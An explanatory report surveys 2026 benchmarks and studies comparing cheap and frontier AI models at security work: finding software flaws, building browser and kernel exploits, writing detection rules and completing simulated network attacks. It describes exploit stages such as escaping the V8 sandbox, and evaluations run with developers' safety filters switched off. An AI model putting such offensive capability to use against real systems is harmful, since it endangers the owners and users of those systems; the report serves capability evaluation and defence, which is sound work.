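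*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) examined when starting new runs becomes as useful as continuing a long one. It measured performance in Elo points, the chess rating scale, on which a 400-point difference means odds of ten to one. Choosing the best of ten times as many independent attempts adds exactly 400 points, because the larger set is ten times as likely to contain the best attempt overall. All four agent systems tested kept improving from 100,000 tokens to 100 million, but their rate of improvement peaked and then declined until a longer run offered no scaling advantage over starting new ones.

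### Holding tokens equal

A difference in scores can also understate a new model's improvement when it uses fewer tokens. On all three coding tests in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5, the new model scored higher than GPT-5.4 with fewer tokens.

In the invented curves from earlier in this section, the strong model solves 50% of the tasks with 1 million tokens, and the weak model solves 44% with 8 million. A table of only these final scores would show a lead of 6 points, but the strong model leads by 41 points when both use 1 million tokens and by 44 when both use 8 million. A single score per model doesn't show these larger gaps, which is one reason to follow Brown's proposal to evaluate models with curves of performance against compute.

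Measuring the budget in dollars could change the result again. If the strong model in this example cost ten times as much per token, the two curves would be identical.

### Newer models and larger models

McFadyen and colleagues' study compares generations of frontier models rather than small models with large ones, which is its main limitation for the question of tiers. A newer model may have better training data, more practice at long tasks and better tool use, as well as more training compute. The diverging curves therefore show that a leading model from 2025 often can't match one from 2026 by using more tokens, but they leave open whether a small model from 2026 could match a large one from the same year. The study also measured tokens, not money, and used one fairly simple harness.

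Comparing the two gpt-oss models is a closer test of the effect of size. Longer reasoning widened the larger model's lead on scientific programming and narrowed it on customer-service tasks, but this is weak evidence of what either model could do with millions of tokens.

*AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a more recent benchmark, has results at that scale. Its agents lay out analog circuits and can check and repair their designs. GPT-6 Astra had an average score of 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task, while the open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with about three times as many (34.5 million). With only one score for each model, we can't tell whether GLM-5.3 had reached its plateau. OpenAI's models put more work into larger circuits, and their scores fell less as the circuits grew. Several of the open-weight models spent a long time even on small circuits, and had less of their budget left for checking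 and repairing large ones.

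## Cheaper models at finding software flaws and other security work

Some of the best evidence that cheap models can compete with expensive ones comes from computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found serious flaws in widely used software, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Restricting a model this way makes most sense if other models can't do the same work, but the security company AISLE soon argued that they can.

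### Eight cheap models and a publicised flaw

AISLE builds systems that find and repair software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the system matters more than the model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Stanislav Fort, isolated the code containing flaws that Anthropic had publicised and gave it to cheaper models, most of them open-weight. He called each model once, without tools. All eight recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The smallest, gpt-oss-20b, cost $0.11 per million tokens.

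The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. Only gpt-oss-120b explained it fully, and Qwen3 32B, which had passed the FreeBSD test, judged the code to be sound. In a third exercise, which used a short program that looked unsafe but wasn't, gpt-oss-20b was right and gpt-oss-120b was wrong. Many expensive models also failed, although AISLE first ran the exercise in May 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 now passes. Fort concludes that no model is consistently best at security work. Each model had only one attempt at the OpenBSD flaw, so luck could also explain some of the changes in ranking.

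After Fort published these results, Chase Brower gave gpt-oss-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD code, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort then tested a group of models three times on each version, and six of them completed every run.

| Model | Flawed code: correct runs | Repaired code: correct runs |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
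| gpt-oss-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

These models raised false alarms in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired code. A model that called everything unsafe would also score perfectly on the flawed version, so the original result is good evidence that a model recognized the flaw only for gpt-oss-120b and perhaps Qwen3. But the repaired code closely resembles the flawed code, which makes it harder to judge than most safe code. Fort accepts that false alarms are a serious problem and argues that the system around the model has to remove them.

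### Putting the search back

The main objection to AISLE's test is that Fort had already done the searching. A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the test to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding one in a haystack. Some of Fort's prompts also hinted at what to look for, and he calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan.

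Finding a flaw can take many runs. Anthropic spent just under $20,000 on a thousand runs on OpenBSD. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* also cites an experiment by the security company Semgrep in which even frontier models with tools but no hints found neither the FreeBSD flaw nor the OpenBSD one.

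AISLE replied with a larger test. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a simple scanner that ran GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time, on every source file in the FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. The scan took ten hours. Together with a scan of OpenBSD and all the benchmark tests, it cost less than $100 in model calls. Hundreds of reports remained after the scanner's filtering. AISLE reviewed the 30 to 40 highest-ranked reports with help from coding assistants, and some described real flaws that nobody had fixed. FreeBSD's maintainers had confirmed at least one by the time Fort wrote.

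This answers much of the objection, because no one told the model where to look. False alarms also fell. When Fort ran the scanner on the 1,653-line file that contained the Mythos flaw, gpt-oss-20b found the flaw in two of three runs and did not report it in any of three runs on the repaired file. But this counts only false alarms about that flaw, not anything else the model wrongly reported. Fort also tuned the scanner's prompts for the broad class of error that includes the flaw. He expects the scanner to miss most of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's full system had found, and he does not report rediscovering the harder OpenBSD flaw.

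False alarms were a bigger problem in an outside test. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 31B. Both seemed to miss the Mythos flaw at first. A second run found it, but along with many false reports.

### What another attempt adds

The benefit of extra attempts depends on whether a model is recognising a flaw, searching for one or proving one. Further attempts can't improve recognition if the model already spots the flaw every time it is given the right code, as all six models did with the FreeBSD function.

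Scanning code repeatedly finds more real flaws but also raises more false alarms. Suppose one of 35,000 files has a serious flaw, and each scan by a cheap model has a 67% chance of finding it but also falsely flags 1% of the other files, or about 350. Three independent scans raise the chance of finding the flaw to 96%, but they falsely flag about 1,040 files, so the reviewer has about three times as much to read.

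Keeping only the files that the model flags in at least two of the three scans would cut the false alarms to about ten and still find the flaw 74% of the time. But that works only if the false alarms are random. Voting can't remove a mistake that a model makes every time, and three of the six models in Fort's test were wrong about the repaired code in every run.

A working exploit solves this problem because it demonstrates that someone can use the flaw to break security. Running it is an automatic check, much like a flag in a security exercise. Extra attempts then help as long as the model has a realistic chance of building a working exploit. If it has none, more attempts only produce more unproved reports for the user.

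### Mythos and the cost of finding flaws

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and concludes that Mythos was clearly a large advance at building exploits, but that it is unclear how much better it was than earlier models at finding flaws on a fixed budget.

At 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Mythos's abilities may not explain all of the increase, because Project Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in usage credits. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. The closest we have to a controlled comparison is a private Anthropic test in which a model has to find a flaw and at least crash the program. Mythos Preview had a real but modest lead, succeeding 76.7% of the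 time compared with 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8.

Mythos found much less in curl, a heavily audited library that other AI tools had already scanned. It reported one minor flaw and four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. But if most of the detectable flaws had been fixed after those earlier scans, we can't infer from curl how Mythos would compare with the other tools on code that nobody had scanned.

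Epoch AI thinks Mythos's advantage in this work is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious, partly because building an exploit confirms that a flaw is real. Both save reviewers' time, which AISLE's $100 figure doesn't include. XBOW, which sells automated security testing, was more impressed. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reported that Mythos was substantially better than earlier models at finding possible flaws, especially when it could read the source code.

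By June 2026, AISLE was making the bolder claim that its system, using widely available models, matched Mythos at finding new flaws. Fort, who made the claim in *Mythos at Home*, also pointed to a tracker at the University of California, Berkeley, where AISLE ranked above Anthropic in four of eight categories, including the total number of flaws found. This shows what a good system can achieve with cheaper models, but not that the models themselves are as good as Mythos, because the totals also depend on how much each company spent, how long it searched and how much its staff contributed.

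### Mid-priced models with more time

In August 2026 XBOW published its *Mid-Year 2026 AI Model Security Research Report*, covering models it tested between January and July. Albert Ziegler, its head of AI, told CyberScoop that cheaper models "leapfrog the big frontier model" because users can afford to give them more time (*AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, 2026). Six months earlier, he said, an open-weight model on a long, complex task "would just get lost".

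The figures CyberScoop quotes from the report don't test this claim, because they compare a new model with an older one from the same developer. GPT-5.5 missed 10% of flaws and GPT-5 missed 40%. XBOW's *Grok 4.5 Poised To Take Over the Middle* provides better evidence. It plots success against spending for XBOW's agents, which try to rediscover and exploit known flaws in old versions of real open-source applications.

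xAI's mid-priced Grok 4.5 solved roughly 75% of the benchmark at a budget of about $1, while the next-best models solved about 65%. It approached 90% at a few dollars and had the highest success rate between roughly $1 and $10. The open-weight GLM-5.2 started producing results at lower budgets, and GPT-5.5 did slightly better at the highest budgets. XBOW attributes most of Grok's advantage to price, because its results were close to GPT-5.5's for the same number of tokens.

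The benchmark may hide differences in the hardest flaws each model can find. It contains only flaws that XBOW had already found, so a model that could find flaws beyond the systems XBOW used at the time would get no credit for them. XBOW's *The Rise of Affordable Models* still rates Mythos above GLM-5.2 and Muse Spark, in some cases by a meaningful margin, but argues that a cheaper model left to run longer could be the better choice when money is short but there is plenty of time.

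Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* reports a similar price advantage in detecting flaws. The newer open-weight GLM-5.3 matched Claude Opus 4.8 at about a seventh of the cost, although its results may not be consistent between runs. It still trailed the two leaders, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-luna. Luna is one of OpenAI's smaller models, so the leaders are not all among the most expensive models.

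The harness can matter more than the model. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes an earlier Semgrep test scored with F1, a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, two set-ups of Anthropic's Claude Code scored 37% and 28%, and Semgrep's purpose-built system scored between 53% and 61%.

### Detection rules and the limit on turns

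Defenders also need rules that search a system's logs for signs of an attack and raise an alert. The CTI-REALM benchmark gives an agent access to threat reports and logs, and the agent must write a working rule. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 50 tasks.

The benchmark normally allows 70 agent messages per task. An agent that runs out scores zero, even for stages it has already completed. At this limit, the open-weight Kimi K3 led the best closed model, GPT-5.6-sol, by 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1, too small a difference to show which is better. DeepSeek V4 Flash ran out of messages on 12 tasks. When Garg and colleagues raised the limit far enough for it to finish, its score rose from 0.51 to 0.62.

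With a limit of 300 messages, an open-weight model scored highest of five leading models, at a very low cost.

| Model | Score | Cost of all 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-flash | 0.74 | $2 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.72 | $32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.71 | $28 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.69 | $50 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.68 | at least $9 |

GLM-5.3-flash cost less than a tenth as much as Grok 4.6 or Claude Opus 5, the two closed models with the highest scores, and about a fifth of the minimum cost for GPT-5.6-sol. Its first place is uncertain. Its score of 0.74 combines a run at a lower message limit with new attempts at the two tasks that had run out of messages, while a complete run at 300 messages scored 0.703. Garg and colleagues therefore claim only that it matches the leading closed models.

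Five of the seven closed models never reached their message limit, so raising it could not have helped them. The extra turns mostly let slower agents finish, which is a weaker result than showing that a model keeps improving as it computes for longer. The official score is also flawed because the benchmark never runs the finished log query. When Garg and colleagues ran the queries themselves, on the 36 tasks where this was possible, Grok 4.6 came first with 0.78, followed by GPT-5.6-luna with 0.75 and GLM-5.3-flash with 0.70. Luna's whole run cost at least 28 cents, so cheap models remained competitive, but the best of them was now closed.

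### Attack puzzles and defensive investigations

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, July 2026) compared offensive and defensive work using the same basic agent. The offensive test, Cybench, has 39 capture-the-flag puzzles. The defensive test, BOTS v1, has 31 questions about simulated intrusions, which the agent answers by searching logs and, if necessary, paying for outside information. Each attempt was capped at $2.10, and the results are averages over three runs.

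| Model | Puzzles solved | Cost per puzzle solved | Investigation points | Cost per 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | $1.16 | 81.0% | $6.76 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 86.4% | $1.45 | 73.0% | $5.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | $3.18 | 93.9% | $2.98 |

On the puzzles, DeepSeek beat Opus for about half the total cost. It still matched Opus's final score when Kassianik and colleagues counted only the puzzles it had solved for $0.80 or less. But GPT-5.5, another high-priced model, solved more puzzles than either and had the lowest total cost.

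Raising the cap from $0.80 to $2.10 increased DeepSeek's score on the puzzles by 10.3 percentage points and Opus's by 18.8, although Opus's figure comes from a slightly different run. On the investigations, doubling DeepSeek's cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, well within the margin of error. A limit of 250 messages cut off 14 of DeepSeek's 93 attempts at the higher cap, so its true gain may be somewhat larger. DeepSeek made 4,450 tool calls at the lower cap and Opus made 603. Kassianik and colleagues explain that a higher cap on a puzzle gives the agent more chances to recover from a false start, while in an investigation it often allows more searches after the agent has already missed the important record.

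Part of Opus's lead on the investigations may come from remembered answers. The questions have been public for years, and Opus earned 50.0% of the points from the question text without tools. GPT-5.6-luna earned only 13.1% that way but 83.7% with tools, so remembered answers can't account for most of its score. It also beat DeepSeek at a lower cost, $3.44 per 1,000 points.

Refusals distorted the offensive results much more. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts at the puzzles, and GPT-5.6-sol refused 106 and solved 9.4%. In a later run, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account, GPT-5.6-sol solved 87.2%.

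## Building working exploits: a sharp divide and how long it lasted

Epoch AI found that Mythos's advance was clearest in building exploits, so this is a good place to look for a true capability tier. Two benchmarks published in May 2026, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, tested this ability on flaws that developers had already fixed.

### Five stages and 300 turns

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine models on 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. V8 is a hardened target, and its standard defences stayed on during the tests. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each of these flaws. The models received a description of each flaw and its official fix, so they didn't have to find the flaws themselves.

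ExploitBench scores models on 16 checkpoints in five stages, rather than with a single pass or fail. In the first stage, the agent gets the engine to run the faulty code. In the second, it triggers the flaw, for example by causing a crash. In the third, it gains limited control inside the sandbox, a barrier meant to contain the damage from a flaw, and in the fourth it gets past that barrier. By the end of the fifth, it has full control and can run code of its own choosing. Automatic checks verify each checkpoint using values that change every time, so a model can't pass by giving a memorised answer.

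Lee and Brumley limited each run to 300 turns. They chose not to cap spending or time, because a spending cap would penalise expensive models and a time cap would penalise models with slow providers. Each model had three runs at each flaw, and the table counts a stage as reached if any of the three reached it.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Limited control | Past the sandbox | Full control | Average cost per run |
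|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $203.93 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $29.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | $35.45 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5.41 |
| GLM-5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6.49 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.77 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.81 |

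All nine models reached the faulty code on at least 38 of the 41 flaws. Mythos Preview took full control on 18, and the eight publicly available models on none. GPT-5.5 came closest, passing all but the last checkpoint on one flaw. When Lee and Brumley ran it in Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness, it passed the last checkpoint on that flaw too.

Other counts differ slightly. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) combines two versions of the test and counts 21 flaws for Mythos Preview. The benchmark's online leaderboard had by then credited GPT-5.5 with two, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* (2026).

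Accounts also differ on who ran the tests. Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic ran all the Claude models and that Lee and Brumley verified the results, but Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic was not involved in the measurements. The discrepancy is less worrying than it would be with human graders, because the checks were automatic.

### Evidence for a true tier

The gap between Mythos Preview and the eight public models opens suddenly at the sandbox. The public models gained limited control in 54 combinations of model and flaw, but got past the sandbox in only two. Mythos Preview gained limited control on 35 flaws and got past the sandbox on 21, or 60%. Lee and Brumley put its rate close to 100%, but they calculated it only on the 21 flaws where it had already succeeded. On most of the flaws where Mythos Preview took full control, it did so in at least two of the three runs, so luck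 can't explain much of its lead.

Running out of turns doesn't seem to be the main cause either. Many of the public models' runs stalled well before the limit. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.1 gained limited control, they took between 155 and 192 turns on average, which left them more than 100. Mythos Preview gained limited control after 139 turns on average and got past the sandbox after 206. These averages cover different sets of runs, but they suggest that the public models usually had as many turns left as Mythos needed to go from limited control to getting past the sandbox.

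Lee and Brumley also tested whether coaching would help. In a second set of runs, the harness reminded a model to submit its work after 50 turns without a submission, warned it when it had used three-quarters of its turns, and told it to continue if it stopped early. GPT-5.5's runs cost 30% more with coaching, and the number of flaws on which it gained limited control rose from 13 to 22, but it got past the sandbox on one flaw instead of two. Opus 4.7's runs cost 55% more, and it got past the sandbox on one flaw, up from none. No public model took full control.

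The extra spending improved GPT-5.5's results, but only up to the sandbox. Coaching had mixed effects on other models. With coaching, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained limited control on eight flaws instead of 16, partly because technical failures ended more of its runs early. Mythos Preview took full control on 16 flaws instead of 18.

### Equal turns at very unequal cost

The amount of computation in a turn varies by model. Lee and Brumley found about a threefold difference between models in output tokens per turn. The cost of a run varied far more, from $0.77 to $203.93. Mythos Preview cost four times as much per run as GPT-5.5 and 38 times as much as Kimi K2.6. The test therefore shows a large gap between models given equal turns, but it doesn't show whether cheaper models could match stronger ones at equal cost.

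GPT-5.5's result in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, makes this a serious objection. Three Mythos runs on an average flaw cost $612, enough for about 60 GPT-5.5 runs in Codex at about $10 each. The paper describes one case of full control among GPT-5.5's 123 Codex runs, a rate of 0.8%. If that chance were the same for every flaw, GPT-5.5 would be expected to gain full control on about 16 flaws with 60 runs at each, close to Mythos's 18.

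The chance of success almost certainly varied between flaws. GPT-5.5's best run in the common harness was on the flaw it later succeeded on in Codex. Mythos took full control in all three of its runs on that flaw, so it was probably easy. If GPT-5.5 had no realistic chance on the other 40, 60 runs on each would have added nothing. But three runs per flaw are too few to distinguish a chance of zero from one of 1% or 2%, and at these prices that difference matters a lot.

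Lee and Brumley argue that the public models are limited by their reasoning, not their budget. They base this partly on a claim that each new stage takes roughly ten times as many turns as the one before, but their own measurements don't show such an increase. Mythos needed an average of 63 turns to reach the faulty code, 139 to gain limited control and 206 to get past the sandbox. Even if the number of turns did grow tenfold with each stage, that would be a reason to try a limit of 3,000 turns, since a model might need that many for the next stage. The runs that stalled early are much better evidence for their view.

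The common harness may also have held some models back. It didn't shorten a long history, whereas Codex manages the history for the model. With Codex, GPT-5.5 gained limited control on 20 flaws instead of 13, at about a fifth of the cost. The public models could therefore have scored higher, even within 300 turns. The harness doesn't explain Mythos's lead, though, because Mythos used the same basic one.

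### What a much larger budget would have had to show

To support the weakest claim, overtaking at unequal budgets, a public model would have to take full control on more than 18 flaws at any budget, perhaps with 3,000 turns or several hundred runs per flaw. To show parity at equal cost, it would have to reach about 18 at $612 per flaw. Its successes would also have to cover several kinds of flaw, as Mythos's did, because dozens of extra successful runs on one easy flaw would not close the divide.

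Showing that a public model has the same ceiling as Mythos would be much harder, because Mythos would need the larger budget too. Mythos may well have run short of turns itself, since the runs in which it got past the sandbox took 206 turns on average to do so, leaving fewer than 100 for the final stage. A public model would have to keep improving after Mythos had levelled off, until it matched Mythos's results.

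If instead the public models stayed near zero through one or two tenfold increases in spending, while Mythos held or extended its lead, price could not explain the gap, and that would be convincing evidence for a tier. Lee and Brumley tested only one turn limit, so their data can't show which would happen. ExploitGym has a small test of longer runs.

### ExploitGym's 898 cases

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 cases from real software: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent starts with an input that triggers a known flaw and has to develop it into a working exploit. It has one attempt of up to two hours, and in the main test the target's standard defences are switched off. A case counts as solved only if the agent obtains a secret string from the target and a judge finds that it used the assigned flaw.

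Wang and colleagues then repeated each model's solved cases with the defences on.

| Model | Cases solved | Solved again with defences on | Secret string obtained by any route | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 226 | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 210 | $34.55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 65 | $25.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | 36 | $21.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | 18 | $9.02 |
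| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 | 9 | $3.40 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 11 | $6.39 |

GPT-5.5 is much closer to Mythos here than on ExploitBench. It solved three-quarters as many cases as Mythos overall, but more on the Linux kernel, 22 against 12. If any route to the secret string counts as a success, the two models score nearly the same. The largest drop is from these two models to the rest, with GPT-5.4 in between.

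Much of the difference between the two benchmarks probably comes from the defences. On V8 alone, Mythos solved 38 cases and GPT-5.5 solved 27 with the defences off. With them on, Mythos still solved 17, but GPT-5.5 solved only three. ExploitBench always leaves the defences on, so it tests the models under the condition where Mythos was furthest ahead. Changing that one setting could make the same two models look similar in capability or in different tiers.

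Because two hours was too short for many runs, Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 up to six hours per case. Opus solved about 15 cases in the first half-hour and almost none afterwards. Mythos was still solving new ones well after two hours and showed no clear plateau. The two models diverged with more time, so the two-hour test understated the gap between them.

The result leaves some room for doubt because Opus 4.6 often stopped before the two-hour limit, using only 67 minutes per case on average, and a higher limit wouldn't help in those cases. The newer Opus 4.7 stopped after 14 minutes on average, often because it had concluded that the flaw couldn't be exploited, and it solved fewer cases than Opus 4.6. Nobody tested either model with many fresh attempts. The comparison is also between two generations of Anthropic's models rather than a cheap model and an expensive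 one.

All these runs had the developers' safety filters switched off. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit, and in 88.2% of cases the filters blocked it before its first tool call. The results therefore measure what the models can do without filters, and an ordinary customer would have got far less help from GPT-5.5.

### From a private model to the leading closed models

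Cheng and colleagues predicted in May that models as capable as Mythos Preview would become widely available within six to 12 months. The first one appeared in June, according to OpenAI's figures. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6-sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third of the output tokens. Penligent, a security company, quotes the scores from OpenAI's table as 73.5% for GPT-5.6-sol, 74.2% for Mythos Preview and 78% for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.

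Epoch AI explains that an ExploitBench percentage is the average share of the 16 checkpoints that a model reaches. On the May leaderboard, Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 of 16 with coaching, or 62%, so OpenAI's 74.2% must come from a different set-up or scoring rule. OpenAI's table is good evidence that the two models were close, but its figures aren't comparable with the leaderboard's.

The gap between Mythos Preview and every public model lasted about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. A newer model closed it, and there is no published case of an older model doing so by running longer.

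In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assessed Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot released the model's weights. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in security (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026). Kimi K3 did not gain full control through any of the 41 flaws, while the leading US models did so through an average of 20.

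Refusals don't explain Kimi K3's zero, because the institutes switched off the US models' safeguards and Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits. But the assessment gives no costs and no results at larger budgets, so it leaves open the same question as Lee and Brumley's paper. It does show that the divide, which in May separated one private model from all the others, had moved by July to separate a group of closed US models from the best open-weight model. That model's score was close to the 34% that GPT-5.5 had reached with coaching on the May leaderboard.

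ExploitBench soon stopped being useful for ranking the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in early September, according to Eatransform's *OpenAIのGPT-6 Astra、脆弱性の攻撃コード化ベンチマークで満点100%を記録* (2026), a Japanese account of OpenAI's announcement. The same account lists GPT-5.6-sol at 78.5%, five points above the June figure, another sign that small differences between published scores mean little.

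By then the 41 flaws and many transcripts of models working on them had been public for months, so a later model could have learned from them in training. But OpenAI also tested Astra on flaws published between June and August, and it took full control much more often than its predecessor, which memory of the benchmark can't explain.

### Open-weight models catch up with spring's leaders

The newest ExploitGym scores come from a slightly smaller set of 869 cases with a six-hour limit. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists the public results.

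| Model | Cases solved, of 869 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 293 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 247 |
| GLM-5.3 | 130 |
| GPT-5.5 | 129 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61 |
| GLM-5.2 | 39 |

In a rough test of the effect of more time, GPT-5.5's success rate was 13.4% with two hours and 14.8% with six, and GPT-5.4's rose from 6.0% to 7.0%. These were separate runs on slightly different sets of cases, so the true gains could be somewhat larger or smaller. By contrast, GLM-5.3 solved more than three times as many cases as GLM-5.2. An open-weight model had caught up with GPT-5.5 within months, though it still solved fewer than half as many cases as GPT-5.6-sol.

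GPT-5.6-sol also cost more, at about $147 per case compared with $35.43 for GPT-5.5, so four GPT-5.5 attempts would cost about as much as one GPT-5.6-sol attempt. Those four attempts would have to raise GPT-5.5's coverage from 14.8% to 33.7% to match GPT-5.6-sol, and no published result shows whether they would.

Further training can have a similar effect to a new model generation. A security model built on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 211 cases, nearly 60% more than Flash itself, according to 机器之心's *国产安全大模型的最强扫地僧！跨越从发现到利用漏洞的天堑* (2026), a promotional article in the Chinese technology press. Developers can also deliberately reduce a model's hacking ability, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, according to AsiaOne's October report, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). A low score for that model would be a poor guide to what open-weight models in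 general can do.

Open-weight models can now also complete exploits for a major browser. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, a November report for Epoch AI, Lee (2026) found that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six releases of Firefox at roughly $1,000 each. Mythos Preview's total bill on ExploitBench came to about $1,400 for each flaw on which it took full control. The targets and conditions were different, so these figures don't show which model is better, but far more people can afford $1,000 than could get access to Mythos in May.

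The most direct claim of a cost advantage is also from November. Wang, Guo and colleagues report that an open-weight system built on GLM-5.3 solved 157 ExploitGym cases at an average of $20.91 per case attempted, against 129 at $35.43 for GPT-5.5. The two systems differed in harness, model generation and amount of compute, so the result can't show that test-time compute made the difference. The tests also differed, since the open-weight system attempted 485 cases selected by the team's experts, with eight hours for each, while GPT-5.5 attempted all 869, with six hours for each.

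## Simulated attacks on whole networks

In ExploitBench and ExploitGym, the model starts with a known flaw and finishes when it has a working exploit. A real intruder also has to move from one machine to the next until it reaches something valuable. Cyber ranges, simulated networks where researchers can safely run attacks, test the whole attack. The agent gets a goal and has to plan, work through a long series of steps and recover from its failures without human help.

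Much of the public evidence comes from The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network that AISI used in its study of success curves. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the network has about 20 machines, and the attack is a chain of 32 steps.

### Why a chain is harder than a set of puzzles

A model that can't complete one step in a chain also loses every later step, even those it could have managed, whereas a model that can't solve one puzzle in a set loses only one point.

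Small differences in reliability also grow over many steps. If one model completes each step correctly 90% of the time and another 98%, their chances of completing all 32 steps without a mistake are 3% and 52%.

Extra compute can make up much of this difference if the agent notices its mistakes and can try again. A second try at each step would raise the weaker model's success rate per step from 90% to 99%, and its chance of finishing to 72%. But if the model has no chance of completing step 12, it will never get past step 11, whatever its budget. AISI points out that you can't tell from a stalled run whether the model lacked the security skill for the next step or had lost track of a long task.

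### Ten times the tokens or a newer model

Folkerts and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on The Last Ones and on a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. The number of steps completed rose with the logarithm of the tokens used, without an observed plateau. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps completed by up to 59% and required no particular skill from the person running the model.

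Newer models also got further with the same number of tokens. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps on the company network, and Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. The gain averaged about 1.35 steps per release over six successive releases.

The 59% is probably Opus 4.6's own gain, since it would take the model from 9.8 steps to 15.6, and Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* gives its average in AISI's later results as 16. If so, Opus 4.6 completed 5.8 more steps with ten times the tokens, which equals the gain from four average releases, or 13 months of progress at the average rate.

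A bigger budget looks more powerful than a better model here only because Opus 4.6 was already good. The same 59% gain would give GPT-4o one extra step. If GPT-4o gained one step from every tenfold increase in tokens, it would need about a hundred million times as many tokens to match what Opus 4.6 did with 10 million. A larger budget could plausibly make up for one release or a few, but not for 18 months of releases.

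The gain from each release also varies widely around the average. Claude Mythos Preview, announced two months after Opus 4.6 came out, averaged 22 steps compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, a gain about as large as that from the tenfold increase in tokens. It was also the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten runs.

A count of steps makes the earlier models look closer to finishing than they were. In the best run that Folkerts and colleagues recorded, the model completed 22 of the 32 steps, but a human expert would have needed only about 6 hours for those and another 8 for the last ten. (AISI's later estimate for the whole attack is 20 hours, not 14.)

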